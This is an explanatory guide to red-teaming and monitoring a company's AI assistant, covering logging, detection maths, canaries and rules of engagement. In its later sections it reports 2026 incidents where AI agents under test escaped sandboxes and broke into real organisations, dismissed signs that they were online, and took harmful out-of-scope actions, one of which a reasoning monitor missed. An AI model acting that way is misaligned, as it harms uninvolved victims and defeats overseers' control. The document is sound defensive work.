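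A company that hosts its own model should give testers the original model and any checkpoints (versions saved during training) that an intruder could reach. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites research in which access to several checkpoints increased the extraction of training data. The test matters less if everyone who can use the model is already allowed to read all its training data.

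Two exceptions apply to companies that only rent a model. If the supplier trains on customers' conversations, private text may end up in a model that other customers use. The company should turn off this training, since it can't remove the text afterwards. If a product publishes long pieces of writing, the company should check them for copied text, especially after fine-tuning.

Embedding inversion rarely needs its own test. Published results already justify protecting the vector database as carefully as the documents themselves, so the red team should spend its time finding out who can copy it. An inversion test makes sense when someone proposes weaker protection because the database holds only embeddings or because the company has added noise. The testers can try to recover canary passages of the usual length, using an attack trained on embeddings with the same noise.

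The example assistant needs very little testing under these rules. The company rents its model and hasn't fine-tuned it, so it can skip training-data extraction once it confirms that the supplier doesn't train on its data. It should give all 400,000 embeddings the same classification as the salary folder and check the system prompt for secrets. If it later fine-tunes a model on its IT tickets, it should remove any passwords that staff have pasted into them, then plant canaries before training.

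## Would anyone notice the attack while it was under way?

A red team may reach every goal in its plan without anyone at the company noticing. The company should want to know if this happens, because a thief it spots on the first day usually takes much less than one it discovers months later.

### From event to response

Five things have to happen before a company can stop an attack:

1. Some part of the system records the event.
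2. The record reaches the monitoring system that the security team uses.
3. A rule or statistical model there picks out the record and raises an alert.
4. A person reads the alert and recognises an attack.
5. Someone acts, for example by revoking a stolen credential.

In the example assistant, the application logs every question, but the security team's monitoring system never receives those logs, so detection of an attack through the chat window would stop after the first step. Daniels and Muneer recommend sending both application and infrastructure logs to central monitoring. Someone would still have to write the rules that trigger alerts. A red team should report the step at which detection failed, because each failure needs a different fix.

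Detection can also fail when staff decide how to respond to an alert. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. On 27 June, two weeks before that intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning its internal network. According to OpenAI, responders traced the scan to a test in which agents were using a software-package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

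A second alert came on 5 July, after the server had failed. This time the responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and they shut it down. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Stopping the June test might therefore not have prevented the intrusion, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

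### How long discovery takes

OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian government website in June, the statistics portal of the public health insurer Medicare. The two victims learned of the intrusions in very different ways:

| Event in 2026 | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers it | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
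| The victim learns of it | Between 13 and 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| First public disclosure | 16 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says only that staff detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the delay before detection was probably between two and five days. A forum post by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later reconstruction, in which the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security records, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, but Hugging Face doesn't say whether an alert went unread. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes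 on any day of the week.

The Medicare case took far longer. OpenAI found the access while reviewing billions of past agent runs, up to 54 days after it happened, and took at least another 29 days to report it. The report went to a general email address (Gibson, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). Emails released to parliament show that Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the access.

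OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and says it should have handled its response better. Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wants to know why the government's own systems missed the breach.

Dwell time is the number of days an attacker is inside a system before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days across Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before, and a median of 122 days for espionage. In 52 per cent of the investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself, compared with 43 per cent in 2024. These figures cover intrusions of every kind, not just those into AI products, and they leave out any that nobody has found.

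Even a one-day delay in detecting an attack can be too long. The Drift attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases in minutes. Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that when attackers use AI, sensitive data may already be stolen by the time an alert reaches the security team. Detection can then only limit what the attacker does next, such as using passwords found in the stolen files.

### What an AI product should record

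An investigator needs to reconstruct who asked for something, what the system did about it, and which identity it used. For an assistant like the example, that takes six kinds of record:

| Record | Details to keep |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The user, the time, the conversation and the text |
| Retrieved passages | The ID and version of each passage, before and after the permission check |
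| Tool calls | The tool, its inputs and result, the service account, and the user who asked |
| Corpus edits | Who changed which document, when, and by what route |
| Credential use | The identity, the network address, the action, and whether the system allowed it |
| Changes to logging | Who switched off, shortened or deleted a log |

All log records from the same question should carry the same request number. Without it, the ticketing system's log might show only that the assistant's service account updated a ticket, and nobody could tell which of 2,000 employees had caused it. Systems should also record the requests they refuse, since an intruder exploring with a stolen account often tries things the account isn't allowed to do.

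The company should send copies of the logs to a separate account that the assistant's engineers can't alter. Otherwise an intruder with an engineer's login could delete the evidence. Switching off a log should trigger an alert, because detection rules can't match events that weren't logged.

Kutscher criticises the common practice of deleting logs after 90 days, because some intruders have stayed for nearly 400 days. In the Medicare case, an organisation with a 90-day limit would have started to lose its records of 19 June on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw. Storage costs are a weak excuse for an assistant that handles 10,000 questions a day. If the record of each question took 5 kilobytes, a year of logs would take about 18 gigabytes.

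Privacy is a better reason to delete logs. Employees ask about illness, pay and disputes with their managers, and anyone who steals the logs can read these questions, as the SRLabs researchers could on the server they examined. A company could keep the text of questions for three months and the user, time and passage IDs for two years, since most of the signals described below don't require the text.

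Cloud services keep some of these records only if the customer asks for them. In 2025, the default settings of the three largest providers covered administration much better than content. Amazon's CloudTrail log recorded calls to models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, but the customer had to switch on a separate log to keep the prompts and answers. Records of who opened individual stored files were also optional. Google Cloud always logged administrative changes, but for most services it didn't log who read data by default. Microsoft's Azure logged changes to a customer's resources, but it didn't save more detailed logs, including those of its OpenAI service, until the customer chose where to send them.

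Providers revise these defaults, and a company's own engineers may have changed them, so the red team should test the records directly. It can ask a question that contains a marker, open a marked file, edit a marked passage and call a tool, then look for all four events in the monitoring system an hour later.

### A signal for each attack

Each attack in the earlier sections leaves at least one trace that a rule could match:

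| Attack | Signal |
|---|---|
| Stolen service credential | The ingestion account connects from an unfamiliar address, or while the nightly job isn't running |
| Stolen model key | The supplier bills for more calls than the assistant made |
| Poisoned document | A recently edited page starts to appear in answers on a sensitive subject, or the vector database holds a passage with no source document |
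| Permission failure | A passage reaches the model although the user isn't on its list of readers |
| Bulk copying | One account retrieves far more different passages than its colleagues do |
| Membership inference | One account's questions retrieve the same document dozens of times |
| Injection that sends data out | After reading an outsider's text, the assistant tries to contact an unapproved address |
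| Extraction from a fine-tuned model | An answer contains a canary from the training data |
| Theft of embeddings | An account exports the vector database or reads a large part of it |

Some of these signals are much stronger than others. An employee who retrieves many passages may just be writing a long report, but a prompt containing a passage the employee isn't allowed to read is always a fault. Detecting that fault requires a reliable list of who may read each document. If the rule used the same outdated list as the search code, it would miss Ana, who left payroll but stayed on the assistant's list. A nightly comparison of the retrieved passages with the document system's current permissions would reveal her access.

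Detection also depends on what is counted. The departing employee's script barely adds to the assistant's total traffic, so an alarm on the total probably wouldn't go off. Counting each account's traffic separately would make the script obvious on its first day.

An attacker turns stolen embeddings back into text on their own computers, where the company has no logs, so the company's last chance to notice is when the attacker copies the database. In general, attackers can evade any of these detectors, so a lack of alerts doesn't prove that nobody is attacking.

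### Canaries as alarms

Canaries can also serve as permanent alarms, and they rarely go off by mistake. The company can put a fake salary letter in the restricted folder and raise an alert whenever anyone opens it. It can also leave a fake API key on a wiki page, in the build settings or in a server's environment variables. The key gives access to nothing, but any attempt to use it shows the security team that someone has been reading those places and trying the credentials they find.

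The Drift attacker searched the stolen Salesforce data for AWS keys. A victim that had planted a fake key in a support case could have learned of the theft within minutes if the attacker tried the key. But Cloudflare saw no misuse of the real tokens in its stolen cases, so a fake key there might never have triggered an alert.

Canaries produce some false alarms because the ingestion job opens every document each night, and backup programs and virus scanners do much the same. The company has to exempt these programs, but it should exempt the ingestion job only on its usual machine and during its usual hours. If it exempted the whole ingestion account, an intruder who stole that account's credential could open the salary letter without setting off the alarm.

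A canary among ordinary documents needs an obscure subject to avoid false alarms. The example assistant retrieves 50,000 passages a day from a corpus of 400,000, so the average passage comes up once every eight days. A fake page about passwords would constantly set off false alarms, while one about an invented supplier of lift parts should almost never come up. Payroll staff may also open the fake salary letter out of curiosity. Telling them about it would prevent those alarms but warn anyone on the staff who planned to steal the folder.

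In the earlier test plans, the red team proves that it reached the salary folder by opening a canary document there. That canary should have no alarm. If the security team has set one on it, the test will make detection look better than it is, because a real thief might copy only the genuine letters. The test should instead record whether the red team sets off any of the company's permanent canaries on its way to the folder. Before the test, someone should open each permanent canary once to check that its alarm works.

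### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the company installs a detector that examines each question and catches 80 per cent of attack questions. It wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. Staff ask 10,000 harmless questions a day, and one day an attacker asks five more. The detector raises 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 false alerts and 5 × 0.8 = 4 true ones. In general:

share of alerts that are real = (attacks × detection rate) / (attacks × detection rate + harmless questions × false-alarm rate)

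Here, four of the 54 alerts are true, or about 7 per cent. At ten minutes per alert, someone would need nine hours to check them all. Harmless questions outnumber attacks by 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. If the attacker is active on only one working day out of 20, four of the month's 1,004 alerts are true, or 0.4 per cent.

Halving the false alarms would help more than catching every attack. On the day of the attack, it would raise the share of alerts that are real from 7 to 14 per cent, while a detector that caught all five attack questions would raise it only to 9 per cent. Buyers should therefore ask a vendor for the false-alarm rate on questions like their own. The commercial filter that Naseh and colleagues tested flagged 12.6 per cent of genuine medical questions. At that rate, it would raise 1,260 false alerts a day at the example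 company.

The share of alerts that are real also limits what the company can automate. Some thefts take only minutes, so an automatic response is attractive, but locking an account after every alert from this detector could lock out 50 honest employees a day. An attempt to use a canary credential is a much safer trigger, since an honest employee has no reason to try one.

### Combining two signals

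A company can reduce false alerts by waiting for two signals to agree. Suppose a second detector looks at which passages a question retrieves rather than at its wording. It flags 75 per cent of attack questions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, both will flag a harmless question only 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.005 per cent of the time, or once every two days:

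| Rule for raising an alert | False alerts a day | True alerts from five attack questions | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 50 | 4 | 7% |
| Either signal | 149.5 | 4.75 | 3% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.5 | 3 | 86% |
| Both, with 40% of the wording detector's false alarms also triggering the other | 20 | 3 | 13% |

Requiring both signals means missing two in five attack questions instead of one in five, which is acceptable if the remaining alerts are mostly real. But the last row shows how much the benefit depends on the signals being independent. Payroll staff, for example, ask about salaries all day. Their wording may look suspicious and their questions retrieve restricted passages, so the same innocent activity can trigger both detectors, in which case the second signal adds little.

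Developers can check this by running both detectors on ordinary logs from a month (20 working days). If the detectors' errors are independent, both should flag the same harmless question about ten times. If this happens 400 times, as in the last row, the developers need a different second signal, such as a login from an unfamiliar address.

Grouping alerts by account can also help. Suppose the company raises an alert only when the wording detector flags two questions from the same person in a day. If each of the 2,000 employees asked five questions a day and the detector's errors were independent, this rule would produce about one false alert every two days. An attacker who asked all five attack questions from one account would trigger it 99 per cent of the time, so about two-thirds of that day's alerts would be real. However, if ten payroll employees accounted for all 50 false flags, the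 rule would raise ten false alerts a day, and only 9 per cent of alerts on the day of the attack would be real. The company could compare payroll staff with one another instead of with everyone else.

### Should alerts stay on during the test?

Published guidance seems to disagree about whether the defenders' monitoring should run as normal during an assessment. AISI Japan warns that a red team can fill intrusion-detection systems with records. It advises the team to consult the people responsible and then ask for temporary changes "as necessary", which may include suppressing alerts or excluding the target from monitoring. Google's AI red team, however, uses its exercises to test the defenders. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that the team must log everything it does in detail, partly so it can later compare the log with what the defenders detected and missed.

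The two approaches serve different goals. A team that wants to find as many weaknesses as possible in three weeks may send thousands of prompts, and there is little point in alerting staff to each one. But a company that switches off its alerts learns nothing about whether they work, and a real intruder may arrive while they are off. Suppression also fits poorly with AISI Japan's own definition of red teaming, which includes checking how well an organisation's response arrangements work. The guide doesn't require suppression, though, because the words "as necessary" allow either approach.

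One engagement can do both if it separates them in time:

| Phase | Who knows about it | What happens to alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A few realistic attacks | Only a small control group | They stay on, and staff respond as usual |
| A wide search for weaknesses | Everyone concerned | The system still records and raises them, but sends those from test accounts to a separate queue |
| A repeat of the attacks that nobody noticed | The red team and the defenders work together | They stay on while the defenders write new rules |

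The unannounced phase should come first, because staff who know about a test will watch the logs more closely than usual. Only an unannounced test shows how they normally respond, but it can waste their time, and they may shut down a working service to stop a simulated attack. Announced tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and they are enough for checking whether the system records an event and whether a rule matches it. At least one unannounced step should take place at a weekend, when fewer people may be watching.

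The separate queue in the second phase is safer than suppression. The rules keep running, so the company can see which attacks they caught. Alerts that don't come from a test account still reach the security team as usual.

AISI Japan also tells teams to prepare for a real attack during the test, so that nobody mistakes it for part of the exercise or responds too late. Defenders can use Google's activity log to tell the red team's actions from an intruder's. In the unannounced phase, the control group should check the log whenever the defenders report something suspicious. They should treat any activity missing from the log as a real attack, and check that logged activity stays within the agreed limits. OpenAI's responders correctly identified the scan of 27 June as part of a test, but that didn't make it safe to let the agents continue.

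### Measuring detection

Suppose the red team carries out the stolen-account scenario on a Monday without warning the defenders. The results might look like this:

| Step | Time | Recorded? | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in as the engineer | 09:00 | Yes | None |
| Look up the ingestion credential | 09:40 | Yes | None |
| Use the credential from outside the company | 11:00 | Yes | 11:05 |
| Open a folder that contains a permanent canary | 11:20 | Yes | 11:21 |
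| Add a marked passage directly to the vector database | 13:00 | No | None |
| Call the supplier's model from outside | 14:00 | No | None |

An analyst reads the alerts at 10:00 on Tuesday and recognises an attack. By 15:00 the company has revoked the credentials, and the red team confirms that they no longer work. That gives four measures:

- **Share of steps recorded:** 4 of 6.
- **Share of steps alerted:** 2 of 6.
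- **Time to detect:** 25 hours, from the first step until a person recognised the attack.
- **Time to contain:** 5 hours, from then until the attacker lost access.

Some companies count the time to contain from the start of the attack, which would make it 30 hours here, so the report should state its definition. The measurement should end only when a test shows that the access is gone. If nobody notices the attack before the engagement ends, the team should report that it went undetected for, say, 15 working days. Leaving that attack out of an average would make the company look faster than it is.

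The percentages come from only six steps, so the table is more useful. The first two steps left records that no rule matched, and the company could write a rule to flag an engineer looking up a service credential. The last two left no records, so the company would need to collect those logs before any rule could help. The longest delay came after the first alert, which appeared about two hours into the attack but went unread for almost 23 hours. A faster detector would barely have changed the result, but paging someone for this kind of alert might have cut most of the delay.

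A company could increase the share of attack steps that trigger an alert by raising an alert for everything, so the team should report the number of false alerts per day alongside that share.

### Turning each finding into a rule

In mid-2026 OWASP released version 1.0 of its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which divides an assessment into eight phases. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, the last phase pairs each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it. Successful attacks become monitoring rules for defenders and automatic tests that run whenever developers change the product. The manual's measures include recall, which is the share of attacks that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate. OWASP released the manual for public comment, so details may change.

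Suppose the red team found that a marketing employee's account could get text from the salary folder. The developers first have to repair the permission check, since an alert would arrive only after the employee had read the text. They would then add a detection rule that raises an alert whenever the model receives a passage the user isn't currently allowed to read. This is better than a rule that looks for the red team's exact question, which the next attacker is unlikely to repeat. Kutscher similarly advises defenders to look for unusual behaviour, such as bulk requests or odd use of access tokens, rather than rely on fixed traces of earlier attacks.

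The defenders should test the rule in two ways before adopting it. First, they repeat the attack on a copy of the system that still has the fault and check that the rule raises an alert. Then they run the rule on the past 20 working days of logs, which contain about 200,000 questions. If it flags 1,000 of them and none is an attack, it will add 50 false alerts a day and needs more work. If it flags three, someone should review each one, since it may be an earlier leak that nobody noticed.

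The defenders should repeat the first test after every major release. If a developer renames the field that holds the passage IDs, for example, the rule may stop matching anything, and the lack of alerts will look the same as a month without leaks.

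## How is an assessment kept within its limits?

A red team that acts like an attacker can cause the same damage. Starting from the engineer's account, it could open real salary letters, give staff a false phone number or stop the assistant from working. It could also stray into other companies' systems. The rules of engagement should prevent this, but several AI developers found in 2026 that an intended limit does little unless a technical control enforces it.

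### What to agree before the first attack

According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's AI red team has few restrictions on what it may target, as long as Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages the system. Testers may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They attack synthetic accounts and never touch real customer data, even when they find a flaw that would let them. They also log everything they do, which protects them if anyone later questions their actions.

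Most companies can't adopt the ownership rule unchanged, because their products depend on rented services. The example assistant sends every question to another company's model. Its owner therefore has to decide, for each rented service, which parts are its own to test.

The rule about customer data is easier to copy, but a team that adopts it still has to decide how much proof a finding needs. AISI Japan describes three levels: the team can show that an attack might work, gather evidence that it probably would, or carry it out. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from the audit firm Schellman, encourages testers to demonstrate the full impact of a flaw within the agreed scope. With canaries, a team can do that without reading real data such as salaries.

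Live testing should mostly happen while the assistant's engineers are at work and can repair what breaks. The company can agree to exceptions, such as a weekend session to test how staff respond to alerts. Someone from the control group, the few people who know about the unannounced attacks, should be reachable by phone during every session.

AISI Japan advises the team to handle any problems the test itself causes through the company's existing incident procedure, if it has one. Both sides should agree in advance how much damage they expect, when the team must stop or may continue, and how they will repair any faults. A stopping condition works best if a tester can recognise it without discussion. For example, "stop if the assistant takes more than 30 seconds to answer" is clearer than "stop if the service deteriorates".

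The team should report an urgent, critical flaw immediately instead of saving it for the final report. Suppose on the second day it finds an administration page that anyone on the internet can open. Fixing the page may alert the defenders and spoil the unannounced part of the test, but a real attacker could find the page that night. The control group should get the page fixed and accept a less informative exercise.

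After the attacks, AISI Japan wants the company to suspend or delete the temporary accounts and restore any defences it had relaxed. An AI system needs further clean-up. If the team added a marked passage directly to the vector database, deleting wiki pages won't remove it, because the passage has no source document. The team should therefore list every page, passage, ticket and account as it creates them, and the company should check the list at the end. The company should also replace any working credential the team found, because the team's notes now contain a copy.

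If outsiders carry out the test, those notes leave the company. AISI Japan recommends a contract that covers confidentiality and security measures, forbids subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. It also suggests a clause on who is liable if the test causes damage.

### Rented and in-house components

How a team can test a component depends on who owns it. Testers have to treat a rented model as a black box, and AISI Japan warns that the model's provider may share few logs. They also have to avoid sending a rented service floods of requests, or single requests that use an unusual amount of computing power. They can examine the internals of an in-house component, and can even overload it deliberately as long as nobody outside the company depends on it.

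Parts of the system around a rented model stay in scope. Schellman says that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic secure their own endpoints and networks, while the customer must protect its API keys, control how the application displays the model's output, and monitor usage to avoid a large bill. For the example assistant, the team can test who can read the API key but shouldn't attack the provider's server.

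In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google let cloud customers test their own resources without asking first, though Amazon limited this to listed services. None of them allowed customers to interfere with one another's systems, and Amazon and Microsoft separately restricted denial-of-service tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies that year were stricter about attacks on the model itself, prohibiting customers from bypassing its safeguards without the developer's agreement.

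Because providers revise these terms, the company should check the current version before each assessment. If the plan includes jailbreaks, the company should also get written permission from the provider that names the accounts, dates and kinds of test. An automated abuse filter can't distinguish a red team's prompts from a criminal's. If the provider suspended the assistant's API account halfway through the test, 2,000 employees would lose the service.

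The team should therefore use a separate API account. This also stops an automated run of 10,000 attack prompts, as many as staff send in a day, from using up the spare allowance under the assistant's spending cap.

### Production or a copy?

An attack on a copy of the system, or staging environment, can't mislead staff or interrupt their work. But developers often build these copies with a few tidy documents and a handful of accounts. Such a copy would lack the outdated reader list that left Ana with access to payroll documents, and it would have no analyst deciding at the weekend whether an alert matters. AISI Japan warns that results on a copy may differ from those on the live system.

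Attacks on the live system show what would happen in practice, but they can slow the system down, and employees may act on an answer the attack has corrupted. A product that learns from its users' conversations may also learn from the attack. AISI Japan tells teams to discuss before testing how far they could restore such a product to its earlier state.

The choice can differ for each attack scenario, so most teams should be able to combine the two:

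| Arrangement | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the live system, using test accounts and canaries | Includes real permissions, alerts and staff | Attacks too damaging to try on real users |
| Develop the attack on a copy, then run one harmless version live | Tests the full attack safely and confirms that the route exists | Whether the damaging version would also work live |
| Attack a copy that has the live settings and permission lists but invented documents | Reproduces outdated access rights without exposing real text | How staff respond, and anything that changed after the copying |

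The third arrangement takes more preparation, because someone has to write believable documents and match them to the real permission lists. It is probably worth the effort for the salary folder, where a mistake during a live test would expose colleagues' pay.

A copy can also affect the outside world if it keeps a live credential or an open network connection. For example, a copied ticketing tool with its original settings might email real suppliers. In 2026, open connections in supposedly isolated test environments led to break-ins at real companies.

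### When AI agents attacked real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how the company searched its test records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company found three cases in which a version of its Claude model had attacked real organisations during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environments.

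On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing by Irregular, as Reuters (2026) reported. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in a post quoted by Willison (2026). These are the causes and the harm that the three companies reported:

| Developer | Stated cause | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access open | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of one organisation's data; malicious code that ran on 15 real systems and led to a break-in at a security company; a break-in at a third organisation |
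| Meta | A misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access | A break-in at one company |
| OpenAI | The same kind of misconfiguration, and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain | A break-in at one real website |

Google confirmed in September that it had also had an incident involving Irregular.

Meta's case may have been more serious than its statement suggests. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed person who says the model also changed the other company's internal systems. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to question its containment, its real-time detection and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

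None of the victims had agreed to take part. By 30 July, Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. At that point, the earliest intrusion appeared to date from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the prompts had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. It withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment in September. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to cause harm to complete a task. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

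Irregular gave its own account in August. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company admitted it had unintentionally left internet access open and failed to notice that a fictional target matched a real domain. It said it had fixed the problems, and promised to improve its documentation and log monitoring and to share information faster. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that the account gives no dates, doesn't name the people responsible for the fixes and offers outsiders no way to check them. His complaint is fair, and a company that hires a testing firm should ask for evidence of each repair, such as the result of a connection test, before the firm resumes work.

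Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them only with new rules for the testers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, asks testers to isolate each environment, state the scope, check that the exercise has a solution and monitor every run. Anthropic adopted the same rules for its own tests.

### Making the limits hold

The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack. A clear written limit would probably have helped. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The company now wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may turn out to be false.

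Instructions aren't sufficient, though. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious code, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. These rates may overstate the risk, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even so, an assessment needs something besides instructions to enforce its limits.

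**Network isolation.** Testers usually block all outgoing traffic and allow only the addresses that the test needs. Anthropic wants them to confirm that this is in place before every evaluation. A direct check is much more reliable than watching for problems during trial runs. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the company's first review involved break-ins to real systems, so a few dozen trial runs would probably have shown nothing unusual. A single attempt to load an outside web page from the affected machines would have revealed the open connection.

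Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it, and testers may learn little about the danger without it. That is true of some evaluations of a model's hacking ability, but internet access makes the other controls more important. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The Record reports that the model planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to real developers. A spokesperson for the institute said its investigation found no harm. There is little reason to take this risk when testing the example assistant. The team's tools only need to reach the assistant, its copy, the supplier's API and a few test addresses, so the network can block everything else.

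**Verified targets.** A target list should contain exact addresses and account numbers, because different organisations can have the same name. In the incident where a fictional target shared a real company's name, Irregular's instructions also included the correct internal addresses, but nothing prevented the model from trying others. Someone at the company being assessed should confirm that it owns every address on the list, and check again on the first day of testing, because cloud providers can reassign an address to another customer and somebody can register a domain that was unused when the team wrote its plan.

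**Live monitoring.** Anthropic now uses software that looks for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor should examine the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons. Anthropic tried a different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. That monitor missed the one involving malicious code because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

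**Solvable tasks.** Agents often look for other routes when the intended target is offline or the task is impossible. Before an automated run, a person should confirm that the target is working and that the goal can be reached within scope. The second check is hard for a red team because nobody knows in advance whether a well-defended system has a weakness. The team can instead give the agent a fixed number of attempts and tell it that reporting failure is acceptable.

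These controls also guard against mistakes by human testers, who can mistype an address or confuse one company's server with another's. But they can't enforce every rule. The ingestion account can read both the salary canary and the real letters, and a network filter can't detect which one a tester is about to open. A human tester should therefore open the canary by hand, using its exact name, and the control group should check the file-access log the same day.

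### A scope statement for the example assistant

The company and the red team could sign the following page, with the target list attached. The control group would have to approve any addition to the list before the team touched the new system.

| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Duration | 15 working days, 09:00 to 17:00, and one weekend session known only to the control group and the red team |
| Starting positions | A new engineer account, four employee accounts with different access rights, and an outside email address |
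| Data | Canaries and invented documents only. If a real record appears, the tester closes it, notes its location and tells the control group |
| Stop at once if | The assistant takes more than 30 seconds to answer, a tool contacts an unlisted address, or real data leave the company |
| Urgent flaws | The team phones the control group within an hour |
| Records and clean-up | The team logs every action and everything it creates. The company removes the accounts and test material, restores its settings and replaces exposed credentials |

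| Included | Where and how |
|---|---|
| Search, permission checks and answers | Live, using the employee accounts and canaries |
| Wiki and ingestion job | Full poisoning attacks on the copy; one harmless marker live |
| Engineer's access and service accounts | Live, on listed systems only |
| Vector database | One marked passage live; other changes on the copy |
| Ticketing tool | Live, using only tickets that the team opened |
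| System prompt | A check for secrets, and changes on the copy |
| Supplier's model | Through a separate test account, plus one request with the live key from outside the network |
| Logs and alerts | Live, with alerts on during the unannounced attacks |

| Excluded | Reason |
|---|---|
| The supplier's and cloud provider's own servers | They belong to other companies, and an attack could affect other customers |
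| Real salary letters, contracts and staff questions | Canaries can prove access without exposing anyone |
| False helpdesk details on the live system | An employee might use them; the copy can show the same effect |
| Flooding the live assistant or the supplier's API | It could stop the service for 2,000 people and breach the supplier's terms |
| Changes to the live system prompt or search code | They would affect every user; a record of the permission and a change on the copy are enough |
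| Stealing an engineer's login | The test starts with an account so that it can examine what follows; a separate test covers login security and fraudulent emails |
| Outside applications connected to staff accounts | The team may list the connections, but using their tokens would mean entering other companies' systems |
| Extraction of training data | The company hasn't trained the model, and the supplier has confirmed that it doesn't train on the company's data |
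| Reconstructing text from embeddings | The company already protects the embeddings as strictly as the salary folder |
| Bribery, threats and pressure on staff | They could harm employees, and the engineer account already represents a compromised insider |

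## How should testing time be divided, and what does a clean result prove?

The scope statement for the example assistant lists what the red team may attack, but it doesn't set how long the team should spend on each part. A sensible start is to look at which attacks have hit other companies. Several organisations count these attacks, and their counts differ mainly because they collect different cases.

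### What the incident counts show

The largest count is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers between November 2024 and October 2025. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that it covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries. Software vulnerabilities gave attackers entry in 31 per cent of the breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time.

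Stolen credentials were the way in for only 13 per cent of the breaches, but part of the fall comes from a change of categories. TechTarget notes that Verizon now separates pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to obtain information or access, from credential misuse. Credential abuse also appears at some stage in 39 per cent of the breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Many intruders evidently get in some other way and use credentials afterwards, as the SRLabs researchers did. An assumed breach tests that later stage.

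Other samples produce other rankings. Identity-related causes such as phishing and compromised passwords dominated the cases that Sophos (2026) handled. Phishing also ranked first in IBM's annual study of breach costs, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Because these rankings depend so much on whose cases are included, a company shouldn't rely on one to shift testing days between credentials and vulnerabilities.

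IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that were breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20 per cent reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application, compared with 13 per cent in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). Neither figure is a share of all companies, because the sample includes only those that were breached. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations, at 27 per cent each. These causes are the best support here for testing exposed interfaces, though each 27 per cent probably represents only about 33 organisations.

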